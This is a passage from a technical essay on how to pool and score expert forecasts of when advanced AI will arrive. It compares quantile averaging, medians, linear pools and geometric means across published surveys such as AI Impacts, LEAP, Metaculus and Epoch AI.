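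Under absolute error, a median is the best report on both the original and the logarithmic scale. But *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2025) shows that transforming both forecast and outcome before squaring the error changes which summary of the forecaster's beliefs the score rewards. Taking logarithms changes the best report under squared error from the mean wait to the exponential of the mean logarithm of the wait, which is smaller.

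### Scoring before the event has occurred

If the capability has not arrived by 2035, timelines can still be scored then by treating every later year as 2035, in both forecasts and outcomes. In Gneiting and Raftery's family, this means setting s(x) to the earlier of x and 2035. This function never decreases, so the capped score is proper. But it is not strictly proper, because an expert whose true median is 2038 gets the same score for naming 2036, 2051 or 2400. Bosse and colleagues make this general point about transformations that cannot be reversed, and consider the loss of information undesirable.

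Suppose the capability arrives in 2029. With the cap, the medians of A, B and C count as 2031, 2035 and 2035, so they are 2, 6 and 6 years too late. The penalty is half the error, which gives 1, 3 and 3, an average of 2.33. The pooled median of 2040 also counts as 2035, so its penalty is 3. Only A's median falls before the cap, and averaging it with the others gives a year past the cap, so the pool gets no benefit from A's earlier estimate.

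The same problem would affect LEAP's three median forecasts for an eight-hour time horizon, which are 2030, 2028 and 2037. If the answer is 2026 and the cap is at 2030, the average penalty for the three forecasts is 1.67, but the penalty for their mean, about 2032, is 2.0.

If the event has not occurred by the evaluation date, the guarantee still holds. The outcome then counts as 2035, and no forecast can be too late. The penalty at level p is

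p × (2035 − q)₊

The penalty falls steadily as the named year approaches 2035 and is zero from then on. It is convex in the named year, so the averaged year never does worse than the experts do on average. If nothing has happened by 2035, A's median has a penalty of 2 and B's and C's have none, for an average of 0.67. The pooled median, 2040, has no penalty.

So a capped evaluation can favour the pool until the capability appears, but count against it if the capability appears early. An analyst who publishes scores only for questions that are still open will see only the cases in which the guarantee holds.

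### Averaging on the scale used for scoring

To restore the guarantee for a single quantile, the analyst should convert each expert's year to the scoring scale, take the mean there, and convert it back:

pooled year = s⁻¹((s(q₁) + s(q₂) + … + s(qₙ)) / n)

On the new scale, the score is an ordinary pinball loss and the pool is an ordinary mean, so the earlier proof applies without change. This pool is a generalised average of the kind Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues studied.

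For logarithms of waiting times, the result is the geometric mean. The geometric mean of 5, 12 and 25 years is 11.4, which moves the pooled median from 2040 to 2037. The table gives penalties on the log scale for four arrival years:

| Arrival | Average expert | Mean of the years | Mean of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 2033 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2046 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
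| 2066 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The mean of the logarithms never scores worse than the average expert. The plain mean scores even better if the capability arrives late, but only because it is a later year.

Taking logarithms also reduces the effect of extreme answers. With expert D included, the plain average of the 10% years is 2073, but the geometric mean is 10.6 years away, or about 2037.

Unlike plain averaging, the method has the weakness that its answer depends on the starting date. Counting from 2026, A's 10% year of 2028 is two years away, but someone who reuses the same survey in 2028 would have to take the logarithm of zero. Bosse and colleagues discuss the usual remedy, which is to add a small constant before taking logarithms. Their rule of thumb is that the constant makes little difference to values more than five times its size, so a constant of one year would change forecasts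 of imminent arrival the most.

The repair is less attractive for a capped score. Averaging the capped medians of 2031, 2035 and 2035 gives about 2033.7, which ties with the average expert if the capability arrives in 2029. But two of the three experts thought arrival by 2035 less likely than not, so it makes little sense for their pooled median to fall before that date. Keeping the plain average as the forecast is more sensible here, even though it may score worse than the average expert on the interim score.

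Scores for probabilities need a different kind of average. Neyman and Roughgarden derive one from each proper scoring rule. The Brier score gives the ordinary average of the experts' probabilities. The logarithmic score gives the logarithmic pool, which takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to one. For each rule, this average maximises the guaranteed improvement in score over an expert picked at random, and the improvement is the same whichever outcome occurs.

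The logarithmic pool of the two bell curves from earlier is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.4 years. If the event comes at the centre, the pool scores 1.26, which is 0.76 better than the experts' average of 2.02. If the event comes five years from the centre, the pool scores 7.59, again 0.76 better than the average. The averaged quantiles have no such guarantee, but they do far better in that case, scoring 3.03. Choosing a method that is guaranteed to do no worse than average under the chosen score may therefore mean giving up a larger gain when the experts are badly wrong.

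### Ranks and comparisons with peers

Tournaments often report how a forecaster did relative to others. If an organiser subtracts the same benchmark from everyone's score on a question, the guarantee still holds, because both sides of the inequality change by the same amount. Dividing every score by the same positive benchmark also preserves it, because both sides are scaled equally. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such "skill scores" are generally improper, since a forecaster may gain by hedging, but this affects the experts' incentives, not the comparison between the pool and the experts.

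The pool can do worse than a typical expert when scores are compared as ratios. Bosse and colleagues divide a model's score by each competitor's score and take the geometric mean of the ratios, so a typical model gets 1 and lower is better. For an arrival in 2033, the interval scores of A, B and C were 12, 28 and 85, and the pool's was 35. The pool's ratios are 2.92, 1.25 and 0.41, and their geometric mean is 1.14. The pool is therefore worse than typical by this measure, although its score was better than the experts' average of 41.7.

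Ranks discard the size of the errors. In the same example, the pool ranks third of four, which is worse than the experts' average rank of 2.33 (from ranks of 1, 2 and 4). The guarantee depends on counting C's large penalty in full, but a ranking shows only that C came last.

### Which score suits someone worried about early arrival?

A decision-maker may care much more about being unprepared for an early arrival than about preparing too soon, and the choice of probability level in the pinball loss can reflect this. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit for each year it runs, and lacking it costs 10 units for each year after the capability has arrived. Running the safeguard is worthwhile once the chance that the capability has arrived exceeds 10%, so the decision-maker should start it in the 10% year.

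If the capability arrives in 2033, relying on A's 10% year of 2028 wastes five years of safeguards, which costs 5 units. Relying on C's 2035 leaves two years without protection, at a net cost of 9 units each, or 18 units. These costs are ten times A's and C's pinball losses at the 10% level, which were 0.5 and 1.8. Following B costs 3 units, so the experts' average cost is 8.7. Following the pool's 2031 costs 2. For this decision-maker, the guarantee means that following the pool can't cost more than following an expert picked at random does on average.

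The calculation counts every year equally. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that each proper score for a quantile is a mixture of elementary scores, which the pinball loss weights equally. In the example, each elementary score is the loss from one yes-or-no decision about whether to run the safeguard in a given year. Someone whose most important decisions fall in the next few years would give the early ones more weight. Scoring on the log scale does this by making the weight inversely proportional to the wait, so a decision 2 years ahead counts ten times as much as one 20 years ahead. The matching way to pool the forecasts is to take the geometric mean of the waits, which puts the 10% year at about 2030 instead of 2031.

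If only one deadline matters, a score for a probability is more relevant than a score for a year. If Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists, the superforecasters' 1% and the domain experts' 9% will get Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.83, and logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 2.4. Neither score supports averaging the experts' years. Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference between the two scores using the ratio of a precaution's cost to the loss it prevents. The Brier score weights every ratio equally, while the logarithmic score gives a ratio of 1 to 100 about 25 times as much weight as 1 to 2, so the logarithmic score suits someone considering cheap protection against a very large loss.

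None of these scores fits a harm that happens all at once. Suppose each year of the safeguard still adds a loss of 1 unit, but arrival without it causes a single loss of 30 units, however late the safeguard would have been. If the capability arrives in 2030, following A wastes 2 units, following B loses nothing extra and following C loses 30, an average of 10.7. The pool's 10% year is 2031, so following it loses the full 30. The penalty jumps as soon as the safeguard is late and then stays flat, so it isn't convex. The decision-maker here should ask the experts for year-by-year probabilities rather than a quantile, because if the yearly risk is rising, the best time to start is when the chance of arrival in the coming year, given that it hasn't happened yet, reaches 1 in 30.

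## Which published AI timelines does the guarantee cover?

The guarantee covers a pooled forecast only if it averages the experts' years at each probability level. Hardly any published AI timelines do this. The clearest exception is the set of means that Müller and Bostrom printed beside their medians. Other surveys and platforms take medians or average the probabilities or odds. They have a good reason not to average years, because one respondent who names a year half a million years away can ruin the average.

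### Müller and Bostrom's means

The mean years were 2036 for a 10% chance of machines that can do most human professions, 2081 for 50% and 2183 for 90%. Each is a plain average, so its pinball loss can't exceed the average loss of the people whose answers went into it. A few respondents belonged to two of the four groups surveyed and are counted twice in the means, so the average expert score must count them twice too.

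The averages leave out everyone who ticked "never". Of 170 responses, that was 2 at the 10% level, 7 at the 50% level and 28 at the 90% level, so the 10% mean covers at most 168 responses and the 90% mean at most 142. The guarantee holds at each level, but because the means cover different groups, there is no single group whose average interval score can be compared with the pooled interval's score. An analyst with the raw data could fix this by keeping only respondents who gave a year at every level.

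Leaving out "never" also changes what the pool means. A respondent who ticks "never" for 90% is in effect giving infinity as their 90% quantile, and one such answer, if kept, makes the mean infinite. If the machines do arrive, that respondent's loss is infinite. The guarantee then holds but is useless, because the pool's loss and the average expert's loss are both infinite too.

Replacing "never" with a finite year keeps the means finite but makes them arbitrary. If we count "never" as 5000, the latest year that respondents could choose, and assume that everyone else gave a year, the three means become 2071, 2201 and 2647. Counting it as 3000 would make them much earlier, and the answers give no reason to prefer either year.

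Even without the "never" answers, the means are so late that the medians may do far better. If the machines arrive in 2030, the interval between the outer means, 2036 to 2183, scores 207, so the respondents' average score must be at least 207 too (ignoring the different numbers of respondents at each level). The interval between the outer medians, 2022 to 2075, scores 53. If the machines arrive in 2150, the means do better, scoring 147 against 803 for the medians.

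### Medians of years

The median of the experts' quantiles has no such guarantee. For A, B and C, taking the median of each quantile gives 2030, 2038 and 2058, which is B's forecast. If the capability arrives in 2090, the experts' 80% intervals score 512, 348 and 65 (lower is better), an average of 308. The median pool scores 348, worse than that average, while the mean pool scores 275.

The median fails here because a few experts give very late answers, as is nearly always the case with timelines, and these make the mean later than the median. When every expert is too early, the average loss equals the loss of the mean year, so the median, being earlier still, has a larger loss. The median does better than the average expert when everyone is too late. For an arrival in 2027, the median pool scores 58 and the average expert 75.

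The median has a weaker guarantee, in that it can't score more than twice as badly as the average expert. If the median year is too early, at least half of the experts named that year or an earlier one, so their losses are at least as large as the median's. Even if all the others were exactly right, the average loss would be at least half the median's. The same argument works when the median is too late. The guarantee also covers the interval score because it holds at both ends of the interval.

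LEAP uses medians for nearly everything. Its panellists give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, and Murphy and colleagues report the median answer at each level. Their "median expert" is therefore not a single panellist, because the person in the middle of the 25% answers may be far from the middle of the 75% answers.

LEAP's charts also contain bands that show how far apart the experts' medians are. These bands look like forecast intervals, but Murphy and colleagues warn that they are not confidence intervals. Scoring them as intervals would score the experts' disagreement and ignore each expert's own uncertainty. For example, the medians of A, B and C run from 2031 to 2051, while their pooled 80% interval runs to 2066.

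*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey about five scenarios of increasing automation, gives means, medians and a "median aggregate" at the 10%, 50% and 90% levels. The guarantee covers the means if each is the plain average of the answers, but it doesn't cover the medians or the median aggregate.

### Fitted curves

The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 produced the most widely quoted timelines. Their analysts fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers, then average the fitted probabilities for each year. The guarantee for averaged quantiles doesn't cover this method, which is a linear pool, though linear pools have their own guarantee under some scores. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the 2023 pool gave a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110.

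AI Impacts may pool its next survey differently. According to Adamczewski, it plans to use his code, which supports several pooling methods. He prefers the median, with curves that pass exactly through each respondent's three points. He also merges the question about tasks with a similar one about occupations, and his version of the 2023 result is 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The guarantee wouldn't cover that pool either.

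Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 and fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. A gamma curve has two parameters, shape and scale, whose product is the mean waiting time. They drew the group's curve from the median shape and the median scale, each taken separately across respondents. That curve reached 50% probability in 2060.

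Zhang and colleagues replaced AI Impacts' method with one that they say is simpler to compute and less sensitive to outliers, and they cite evidence that it produces more accurate forecasts. The change made little difference to the 50% year. For the 2019 survey, their 50% year was close to the one from averaging probabilities. For the 2016 survey, their reanalysis gives 2058, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes the original figure as 2061. The curves differ more at the ends, and the median-parameter curve is steeper. Zhang and colleagues partly attribute this to the gamma distribution, which always reaches 100% eventually and so can't represent someone who thinks the machines may never exist.

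In principle, though, taking the median of each parameter can go badly wrong. Suppose a panel divides evenly into two camps, one with a shape of 1 and a scale of 40 years, the other with a shape of 16 and a scale of 2.5 years. Both camps have a mean wait of 40 years, and their median waits are 28 and 39 years. The median of each parameter is halfway between the camps, which gives a shape of 8.5 and a scale of 21.25 years. The pooled mean wait is then 181 years and the pooled median about 174. If the capability arrives after 40 years, the camps' medians miss by about 12 years and 1 year, while the pooled median misses by 134. No inequality rules out such an error, although real answers vary too smoothly to produce one this extreme.

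If an analyst fitted a curve to each expert's answers and then averaged the years those curves give, the guarantee would apply to the fitted curves, not to the experts' answers. When Adamczewski checked the gamma fits with the worst errors, the worst-fitting point was always the 10% or the 90% point, never the 50% point. This matters because the interval score uses those two points as the ends of its interval. Replacing the gamma curves with exact ones hardly changed the aggregate, but an average over hundreds of people can hide large errors in individual curves.

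Epoch AI had a similar problem in a review of published timelines. The writer Holden Karnofsky had given AI that transforms the economy "more than a 10% chance" by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to the 2060 and 2100 estimates and ignored the one for 2036. The curve reached 10% in 2024 and 24% in 2030. Epoch AI warned that it expected such curves to misrepresent the forecasters' beliefs in some important ways.

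### Metaculus

The guarantee for averaged years does not cover the Community Prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting site. On a date question, each user draws a whole probability curve. Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast, gives recent ones more weight, and describes the Community Prediction as based on a weighted median. Taking that median at each date produces a median pool. Averaging the curves instead would produce a linear pool, which the guarantee does not cover either.

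The guarantee allows weighted averages of users' quantiles if the users' scores are averaged with the same weights. Upper limits would be harder to deal with, because many questions stop at a final date and let users put probability beyond it. A user's 90% quantile may then have no year, just as when a user puts probability on "never".

The guarantee would not hold under Metaculus's own scoring. Its Baseline score is derived from the logarithmic score (*Scores FAQ*), under which averaged quantiles can do worse than the average forecaster.

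### Geometric means

The geometric mean of waiting times reduces the influence of extreme answers without discarding them. The guarantee still holds if the score also uses logarithms, but it can fail under the ordinary pinball loss. The median waits of A, B and C are 5, 12 and 25 years, and their geometric mean is 11.4. If the capability takes 60 years, the experts' losses are 27.5, 24 and 17.5, an average of 23.0, while the pool's loss is 24.3. The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary mean, so this pool does worse than the average expert whenever all three are too early.

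Geometric means of odds are more common in practice. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4. Epoch AI's review used this method to combine five judgment-based forecasts, weighted by how far its staff trusted each one:

| Forecast | Weight | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey (2022) | 0.08 | 2029 | 2059 | 2148 |
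| Metaculus (October 2022) | 0.23 | 2025 | 2039 | 2193 |
| Samotsvety (eight members of a forecasting team) | 0.40 | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 2026 | 2040 | 2077 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 2024 | 2060 | 2241 |
| Geometric mean of odds | | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 |
| Weighted mean of the years | | 2025 | 2045 | 2140 |

The last row is not in the review but follows from the others. The two pools agree on the 10% and 50% years and differ by 33 years at 90%. If we treat the five as forecasts of the same event and it comes in 2040, the pool of odds scores 82, while the average forecast and the mean of the years both score 115. If it comes in 2150, the pool of odds scores 512, which is worse than the average forecast's 425, and the mean of the years scores 216. So a published pool of odds can score worse than the average forecast, but only if the event comes very late.

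For a single deadline, the geometric mean of odds is the logarithmic pool, which has a guarantee under the logarithmic score. But it works only if no forecaster is completely certain, because a single forecast of 0% makes the pooled probability 0%. Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave 0% or 100%, and Adamczewski concluded that the method couldn't be used there.

Epoch AI combined five forecasts from explicit models differently, by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. It reasoned that each model makes its own assumptions, so a model's weight can represent the chance that its assumptions are right. The years in the review's table could not be averaged, because the table lists two models' medians only as later than 2100 and a third's only as later than 3000.

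The verdicts so far, for the guarantee about averaged years under the pinball loss and the interval score, are these:

| Timeline | How the forecasts are pooled | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, means | Mean of the years at each level, without "never" | Yes, at each level, for those who gave a year |
| Müller and Bostrom, medians | Median of the years at each level | No |
| *Forecasting Transformative AI* | Means, medians and a median aggregate | Only the means |
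| AI Impacts surveys | Mean of fitted probabilities at each year | No |
| Adamczewski's reanalysis | Median of fitted curves | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Medians of two curve parameters | No |
| LEAP | Median of the quantiles at each level | No |
| Metaculus | Median weighted by recency | No |
| Epoch AI, judgment-based forecasts | Weighted geometric mean of odds | No |
| Epoch AI, models | Weighted mean of probabilities at each year | No |

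### Why analysts still prefer medians

The raw answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey show what happens to a mean. Adamczewski lists the number of years that respondents gave when asked for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. One question was about machines that can do every task and another about the automation of every occupation, which the survey calls full automation of labour:

| Question | Mean | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
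|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% | 41.2 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| All tasks, 50% | 1,310 | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| All tasks, 90% | 457,000 | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| All occupations, 10% | 508,000 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| All occupations, 50% | 784,000 | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| All occupations, 90% | 1,010,000 | 35 | 100 | 500 |

The mean wait for a 10% chance of full automation is about 508,000 years, although 85% of respondents said 100 years or less. A single answer of 254 million years in a group of 500 would produce a mean that high.

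The guarantee holds for this mean too. If full automation arrives ten years after the survey, the pool's loss at the 10% level is about 457,000, almost exactly the same as the average respondent's. No more than about 15% of respondents gave dates that were too early, by ten years at most, so averaging reduces the loss by at most 1.5 points. The pool does no worse than the average respondent only because a few respondents' answers make the average loss absurdly large.

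An analyst could delete the absurd answers before averaging, and the guarantee would then apply to the people who remain. The trimmed pool also beats the average of the full panel if the event comes early, because the deleted answers would have scored worst, but it may not if the event comes very late. It is also hard to decide neutrally which answers are absurd when some respondents sincerely believe that full automation is many centuries away.

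The median needs no such decision. It can also include "never" answers, as long as fewer than half of the respondents give them. If Müller and Bostrom's 28 "never" answers are counted as infinitely late, the median for a 90% chance is the answer about 60% of the way up the list of dated answers instead of halfway. This median is later, but it is still a real year.

Another advantage of the median is that it hardly matters whether one takes it over the experts' years or over their probabilities. Adamczewski found that both methods gave the same curve and suspected a theorem. With an odd number of experts, the curves always match. An expert's 50% year is 2040 or earlier exactly when the expert gives at least a 50% chance of arrival by 2040, so the median year is 2040 or earlier exactly when the median probability for 2040 is at least 50%. The same is true of any other level and year. With an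 even number of experts, the usual rule is to average the two middle answers, and the curves can differ. For two experts, the median of the years is quantile averaging and the median of the probabilities is the linear pool. In a survey of hundreds, the difference is negligible.

The median also gives nearly the same result on any time scale, so nobody has to choose between years and logarithms of years. It scores worse than the average expert mainly when AI comes later than most of the panel expected, which is less of a concern for anyone who worries that experts expect AI too late.

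None of this proves that medians are more accurate. Adamczewski says that choosing the median has a high impact on the results, but he rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He chose it over the mean of probabilities only because it gives the same answer in both directions. No track record could yet settle which is more accurate for long-range AI questions.

### LEAP's question about AGI

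LEAP asked panellists how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when they expected this agreement if it does happen. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

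The experts' median answers were an 80% chance that AGI happens and, if it does, 2039, 2050 and 2065 for the 25%, 50% and 75% levels. Multiplying these levels by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60% by those years. Someone who held all of these median views would therefore put the chance of AGI at 50% by about 2057, if the curve is straight between 2050 and 2065. Quoting 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not leaves out the condition that AGI happens.

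The published figures are medians, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. But the question's format suits quantile averaging unusually well. No sensible answer to the second part can be later than 2100, so no one can shift the mean by centuries, and people who doubt that AGI will ever exist can say so in the first part instead of ticking "never". If the institute published the means of the conditional years beside the medians, the guarantee would cover those means, and they would still be informative.

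The guarantee would be conditional, however. If the panel comes to agree in some year before 2100, the averaged years will score no worse than the experts' years do on average; otherwise, nobody's years are scored. The first part can be scored either way. Under the Brier score, the mean of the experts' probabilities never scores worse than the experts do on average, because squared error is convex.

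Taking the plain mean of experts' conditional years also gives each expert equal influence, however unlikely they think AGI is. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 90% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, a median of 2040. Another gives it a 10% chance and a conditional median of 2090. The plain mean of the medians is 2065. Weighting them by the experts' probabilities would give 2045. The guarantee would then be that the pool scores no worse than the experts' average score under the same weights, nine to one in favour of the first expert.

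Most AI forecasts carry some condition, even if it is less visible. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". AI Impacts attached the same assumption to its question about tasks but not to its question about occupations. If a war or a ban interrupted research, a strict reading would exclude the forecasts made under this assumption from scoring but keep the occupation forecasts.

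### When the panel changes

Surveys repeat their questions, and different people answer each time. The guarantee is that, on any one question, the pool scores no worse than the average of the people who answered it. This may not hold if someone averages each person's scores first and then averages across people.

For example, suppose X and Y both answer an easy question with the same interval, which scores 10. Only X answers a hard question, and scores 100. The pool scores 10 and 100, an average of 55. X also averages 55, but Y averages 10, so the average expert scores 32.5. The pool seems worse than the average expert only because Y skipped the hard question. Averaging the experts' scores within each question first, and then across questions, removes the problem.

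When the panel changes between surveys, it is also hard to tell whether experts have changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues compared separate samples from 2016 and 2019 and found that the pooled 50% year barely moved, from 2058 to 2060. Among 49 people who answered both times, it moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so small a sample the change was not statistically significant. LEAP can follow individuals more closely. The institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both its first and eighth waves.

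The panel on Metaculus changes continuously. By default, a forecast expires after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. The Community Prediction can move because forecasters change their minds or because the set of forecasters changes.

In a Delphi study, the same experts answer over several rounds, revising their answers after seeing anonymous feedback from the group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 13 such studies about AI. If the organisers averaged the years from the last round, the guarantee would cover how the pool scores against the experts' last-round answers, but not against their first-round answers, which might have been better.

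### Different wordings and different events

The guarantee still applies when experts answer differently worded questions about the same event. In the 2023 survey, the 50% point was 17 years away for respondents who named years and 34 for those who gave probabilities. If the event happens after 20 years, these two figures miss by 8.5 years on average, while their midpoint, 25.5, misses by 5.5. The guarantee doesn't depend on why forecasts differ, so errors can cancel even when the disagreement comes from wording.

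Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed periods and never named a year. For full automation of labour, their median answers were a 0% chance within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. An analyst would have to extend a fitted curve far past the 50-year point to estimate the year when the chance reaches 50%, so the average would depend heavily on the type of curve.

The guarantee does not cover experts who forecast different events, because the proof assumes a single year of arrival. Suppose one expert says that machines will do every task by 2040, another says that they will do every occupation by 2080, and both turn out to be exactly right. Their average loss is zero, but the average of their years, 2060, is 20 years off for either event.

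Whether the guarantee covers AI Impacts' two questions is debatable. The original method gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Adamczewski treats the 69-year gap as an effect of wording and gives the two sets of answers equal weight in one pool. An average of the years would have the guarantee only if he is right and respondents had the same achievement in mind for both questions.

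The outcomes differ more clearly between surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most professions at least as well as a typical human. Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents about more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, but the people they had recontacted about every task. LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work but requires outperforming people near the top of each profession. Samotsvety forecast a system that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test. A "survey of surveys" that averages such dates can't be scored against a single outcome, which is why Epoch AI warned readers to take its own combined timelines with "an extra pinch of salt".

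Sometimes a report misstates the question that the experts answered. LEAP asked experts about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. They used means rather than medians so that the three figures would add up to 100%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose it and someone who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it should both answer 23%, although they expect very different things. The LEAP team corrected its wording and maintained that its main findings stand. The mean answer is still a legitimate forecast of the panel's split, and its squared error can't exceed the experts' average squared error.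 The guarantee doesn't cover the mean as a probability of rapid progress, because the experts weren't asked for one.

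## Is it safer to average the probabilities instead?

LEAP's 23% is an average of percentages, not years. The linear pool applies the same method to a whole timeline by averaging, for each year, the experts' probabilities that the capability has arrived by then. Under the CRPS, the linear pool scores better than the average expert even when every expert predicts too late a date, while quantile averaging gains little or nothing in that case. But the linear pool usually gives a wider forecast, and it scores worse than quantile averaging when the capability arrives near the middle of the experts' predicted years.

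### Which scores guarantee which average?

Averaging the experts' probabilities for one deadline gives a Brier score no worse than the experts' average score, because squared error is convex. The CRPS adds up these scores over all deadlines, so the same guarantee holds for it. The guarantee also holds for the logarithmic score, because the negative logarithm is convex in the probability or density that a forecaster gives to the outcome.

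The gain from averaging probabilities can be tiny. On the tournament's question about whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, the two groups gave probabilities of 1% and 9%, so their linear pool is 5%. If he does affirm it, the groups' Brier scores average 0.904 and the pool scores 0.9025. Under the logarithmic score, the groups average 3.5 and the pool scores 3.0.

The linear pool can score worse than the average expert under the interval score. Suppose one expert spreads all probability evenly from 2030 to 2040 and another from 2035 to 2045. Their 80% intervals run from 2031 to 2039 and from 2036 to 2044. If the capability arrives in 2037, both intervals contain it, so each expert scores 8, the width of the interval. The linear pool reaches 10% in 2032 and 90% in 2043, so it scores 11. Averaging the experts' quantiles gives an interval that is 8 years wide and also contains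 2037, so it ties with the experts.

| Score | Quantile averaging | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss and interval score | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| CRPS | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Brier score for one deadline | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Logarithmic score | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed |

Taylor and Meng write that Lichtendahl and colleagues proved the logarithmic case for quantile averaging as well. That can hold only under extra conditions, because the earlier example of two bell curves with the same centre and different spreads is a counterexample to the general claim.

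### The linear pool's gain is the experts' disagreement

Under the CRPS, one can calculate the linear pool's gain before anyone knows the outcome. For a single deadline, the squared error of the mean probability equals the experts' average squared error minus the variance of their probabilities. This is the diversity prediction theorem again, applied to probabilities. Adding up all the deadlines gives

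CRPS of the linear pool = average expert score − D

where D measures how far apart the experts' curves are. If expert i has weight wᵢ and the CDF Fᵢ, then

D = Σ wᵢwⱼ ∫ (Fᵢ(t) − Fⱼ(t))² dt

with the sum running once over each pair of experts. The year of arrival does not appear in D, so the gain is the same whenever the capability arrives. Krüger proves this for a wide family of scores that includes the CRPS and the Brier score but neither the pinball loss nor the logarithmic score. (A sentence after the proof drops the minus sign in front of D; the proposition itself is right.)

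Suppose one expert is certain of 2030 and another is certain of 2050. Their curves differ by 100 percentage points for 20 years, and each expert has a weight of ½, so D = ½ × ½ × 20 = 5. The quantile average puts 100% on 2040, while the linear pool puts 50% on each expert's year. When a forecast puts 100% on one year, its CRPS is the number of years it misses by.

| Arrival | Average expert | Quantile average | Linear pool |
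|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| 2033 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 2040 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2060 | 20 | 20 | 15 |

If AI arrives in 2027, both experts are too late and quantile averaging gains nothing. The linear pool does better because it still gives 2030 a 50% probability. For every deadline between 2030 and 2050, one expert is right and the other is completely wrong, so their squared errors average ½. The pool's probability of 50% has a squared error of ¼. That difference of ¼ over 20 years gives the gain of 5.

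If the capability arrives in 2040, the experts' errors cancel and the quantile average is exactly right. It scores better than the linear pool for any arrival between 2035 and 2045, the middle half of the gap between the experts' dates. If every date from 2030 to 2050 were equally likely, the two methods would score the same on average. An analyst needs a reason to think the true date lies between the experts' dates, and not near one of them, to prefer quantile averaging here.

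Quantile averaging is more attractive when the experts are uncertain. Suppose the two experts instead give bell curves centred on 2030 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Their curves overlap, and D falls to 2.4. Quantile averaging then scores better than the linear pool for almost any arrival between 2030 and 2050. But the linear pool scores better if both experts' forecasts are far too late. For an arrival in 2020, it scores 12.8, compared with 14.5 for the quantile average and an average of 15.2 for the experts.

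LEAP's three medians for an eight-hour time horizon, 2028, 2030 and 2037, may be a real example of forecasts that are all too late. If the answer is 2026 and we treat each forecast as putting all its probability on its median, averaging the probabilities scores 3.7 and averaging the quantiles scores 5.7. Real forecasts would put some probability on earlier years, so the difference would be smaller.

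The gain depends entirely on disagreement among the experts. If they are all certain of 2050, D is zero and the linear pool has the same error as each of them.

### Why a narrower forecast can be better

Both methods give a forecast whose mean is the average of the experts' means, as Lichtendahl and colleagues showed. They differ in spread. The variance of the linear pool is

average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

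Quantile averaging drops the second term. Cooke (2022) proves in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the variance of the quantile average never exceeds the average of the experts' variances, and that the two are equal only if the experts' curves have the same shape and spread. For the two experts with even spreads, the standard deviation is 2.9 years for the quantile average and 3.8 years for the linear pool.

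The extra width is a fault if the experts are already calibrated. Suppose the experts' scores match, on average, the scores their own forecasts imply. Mixing their curves adds spread, so the linear pool's implied expected CRPS is D worse than the experts' average, but its actual CRPS is D better. The pool's forecasts are therefore underconfident, and Krüger shows that the gap between the implied and actual scores averages twice the expected disagreement.

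Quantile averaging is also underconfident in this situation, but less so. In one of Krüger's simulations, three forecasters each see one of three equally useful signals and report the correct forecast given that signal. The average variance is 4.17 for the linear pool and 3.50 for the quantile average, but both forecasts have the same centre, and its mean squared error is only 2.83. Neither method narrows the forecast enough to reflect how much more the three forecasters know together than any of them knows alone. The two methods score almost the same, with an average CRPS of 0.95 for quantile averaging and 0.96 for the linear pool. The best single forecaster scores 1.05, and someone who saw all three signals would score 0.68.

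Real linear pools are not always too wide. Krüger also pooled ten forecasts, based on different lengths of past data, for four exchange rates against the US dollar. The equally weighted pool was significantly underconfident for the Canadian dollar and the pound but not for the euro or the yen.

### What happens when experts are overconfident?

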